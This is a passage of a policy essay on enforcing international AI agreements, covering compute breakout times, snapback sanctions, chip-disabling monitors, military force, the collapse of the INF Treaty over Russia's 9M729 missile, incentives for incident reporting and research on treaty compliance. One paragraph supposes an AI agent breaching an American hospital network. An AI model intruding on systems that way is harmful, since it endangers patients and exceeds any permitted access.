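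The injured party can match the violation instead. With AI, it could do so unusually quickly if it had kept its chips and staff. A country with a million idle chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, against 97 days for a violator with 30,000, though preparing the data and code would take longer. Keeping chips switched off but intact would make secret cheating less attractive. It would also shorten every party's breakout time, since a government could openly leave the agreement and start a huge run the same week.

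Sanctions take longer and invite retaliation. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to threaten, and in 2025 China responded to American trade measures by limiting exports of rare earth metals. Both governments can also veto sanctions at the UN Security Council. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that a veto could not block the return of sanctions. If a party complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that the move was valid. An AI agreement could lift some chip controls and include a similar procedure for restoring them.

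Some monitoring equipment might also be able to stop a violation, for example by disabling a chip that does undeclared work. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Shared approval would guard against abuse, but in an agreement between only two states it would let the accused state block the response.

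Force is the last resort. In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed was part of a weapons programme, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then put far more effort into secret enrichment. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the plant inside the mountain near Qom. International law permits force in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, but breaking a treaty is not in itself an armed attack that would justify self-defence. A strike by the United States or China on the other's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Sabotage or a cyberattack would be less conspicuous, but the victim could still respond in kind.

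### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and each side then relied mainly on its own intelligence.

The dispute centred on a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2018 the American director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, explained how he believed Russia had disguised it. Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a weapon intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests let Russia develop a long-range missile that could be fired from a vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance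 with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives his account and most of the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret development |
| By 2008 | The United States notices activity that raises concerns, according to press reports |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
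| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | The United States announces diplomatic, military and economic measures |
| October 2018 | President Trump says the United States will withdraw |
| 4 December 2018 | The United States declares a material breach and gives Russia 60 days to comply |
| 2 February 2019 | Both countries suspend the treaty, and Washington gives six months' notice |
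| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Russia denied the charge throughout and made one of its own. According to NTI's *US Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019), Russia asserted on 28 July 2014 that American MK-41 launchers violated the treaty. The United States was installing them in Europe for missile defence, and Russia said they could also fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving either complaint.

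The United States did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, more than three years after it first accused Russia of breaching the INF Treaty. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could not reach the banned range. It later said that a test at maximum range had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the missile if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused, because seeing the missile would not show how far it could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy it. Inspectors who reach a data centre after a secret run has ended would have a similar difficulty, since the chips would look the same whatever they had computed.

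The American response was slow partly because the violation seemed to matter little militarily. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though he warned that it could undermine other arms control agreements. Russia had already deployed its missile by the time Congress authorised $58 million for countermeasures and ordered work on an American missile of the same range.

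Trump also justified the withdrawal by arguing that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which had never been bound by it, according to another briefing from the Congressional Research Service (2019). Russia lost the treaty's protection against new American missiles, but it kept the 9M729 and could now build more without breaking any rule.

The United States first suspected a breach about eight years before Russia deployed the 9M729 missile, which was early enough to respond. But Washington took six of those years to confirm the breach, and nothing it did in the next two stopped the deployment. The best public evidence came much later. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report in which two sets of experts identified debris from Russian strikes on Ukraine as very probably from the 9M729. Ukrainian prosecutors said that one of the missiles had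 flown more than 1,200 kilometres in October 2025. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs of the debris were taken, but markings on the fragments support the identification.

### A missed warning

Under the INF Treaty, the United States at least had obligations it could suspend if it suspected a breach. The September 2026 texts contain no duty to report an AI incident and name no consequence for failing to report one. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to the nuclear hotline, which also carried no penalty for failing to use it.

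Suppose Chinese officials learned that an AI agent from a company in Hangzhou had entered an American hospital network, but they did not report it. The United States could protest or impose trade measures, as it could after any broken political commitment, but closing the incident reporting line in retaliation would also cut off future warnings.

When a government fails to report an incident, the harm comes within hours or days, while the other state may still mistake an accident for an attack. The government that stayed silent gets no lasting lead. It mostly avoids embarrassment, so a modest penalty could be enough to deter it. If it gains 2 when its silence goes undiscovered and loses 3 in trust when it is caught, it does better by reporting once the chance of discovery exceeds 40%. The two governments could agree that a state which misses a report must explain itself within a fixed number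 of days and answer questions at the next regular meeting, much as American and Soviet naval officers did in their yearly reviews.

### Whether treaties change behaviour

Most states keep most of their treaties, but scholars disagree about why. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally intend to honour what they sign, and that breaches usually result from unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, or the time it takes to change policy. They therefore preferred openness, technical help and patient argument to sanctions, which are costly and which governments seldom use.

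George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may show only that states sign undemanding treaties. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement usually offers a larger gain from cheating (G), so the deterrence condition requires a larger penalty (P).

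Later researchers tried to separate a treaty's effect from states' reasons for joining. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund obligation not to restrict certain payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein re-examined the question in 2005 and concluded that much of the apparent effect came from the kind of country that signed. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect.

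The evidence on security is thinner. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after allowing for their reasons for joining. But a review of 224 studies by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) found that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to achieve their intended effects, and that enforcement was the only design feature with the potential to make them more effective.

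These findings support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom more strongly in the case of a long pause on frontier AI, which would require states to give up something they badly want. Chayes and Chayes have the stronger case on incident reports, since a missed deadline may well result from confusion in a ministry or a company's failure to search its logs. The INF dispute doesn't fully support either side. Russia broke the treaty deliberately, but the United States and the Soviet Union had already destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it.

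If two states agreed to an AI pause, researchers would have no similar countries outside the agreement to compare them with, so they would have to judge the pause's effect by what each state gave up. If a company left a finished data centre idle for a year, that would be strong evidence that the agreement had changed something, but postponing a training run it was not ready to start would be hardly any evidence.
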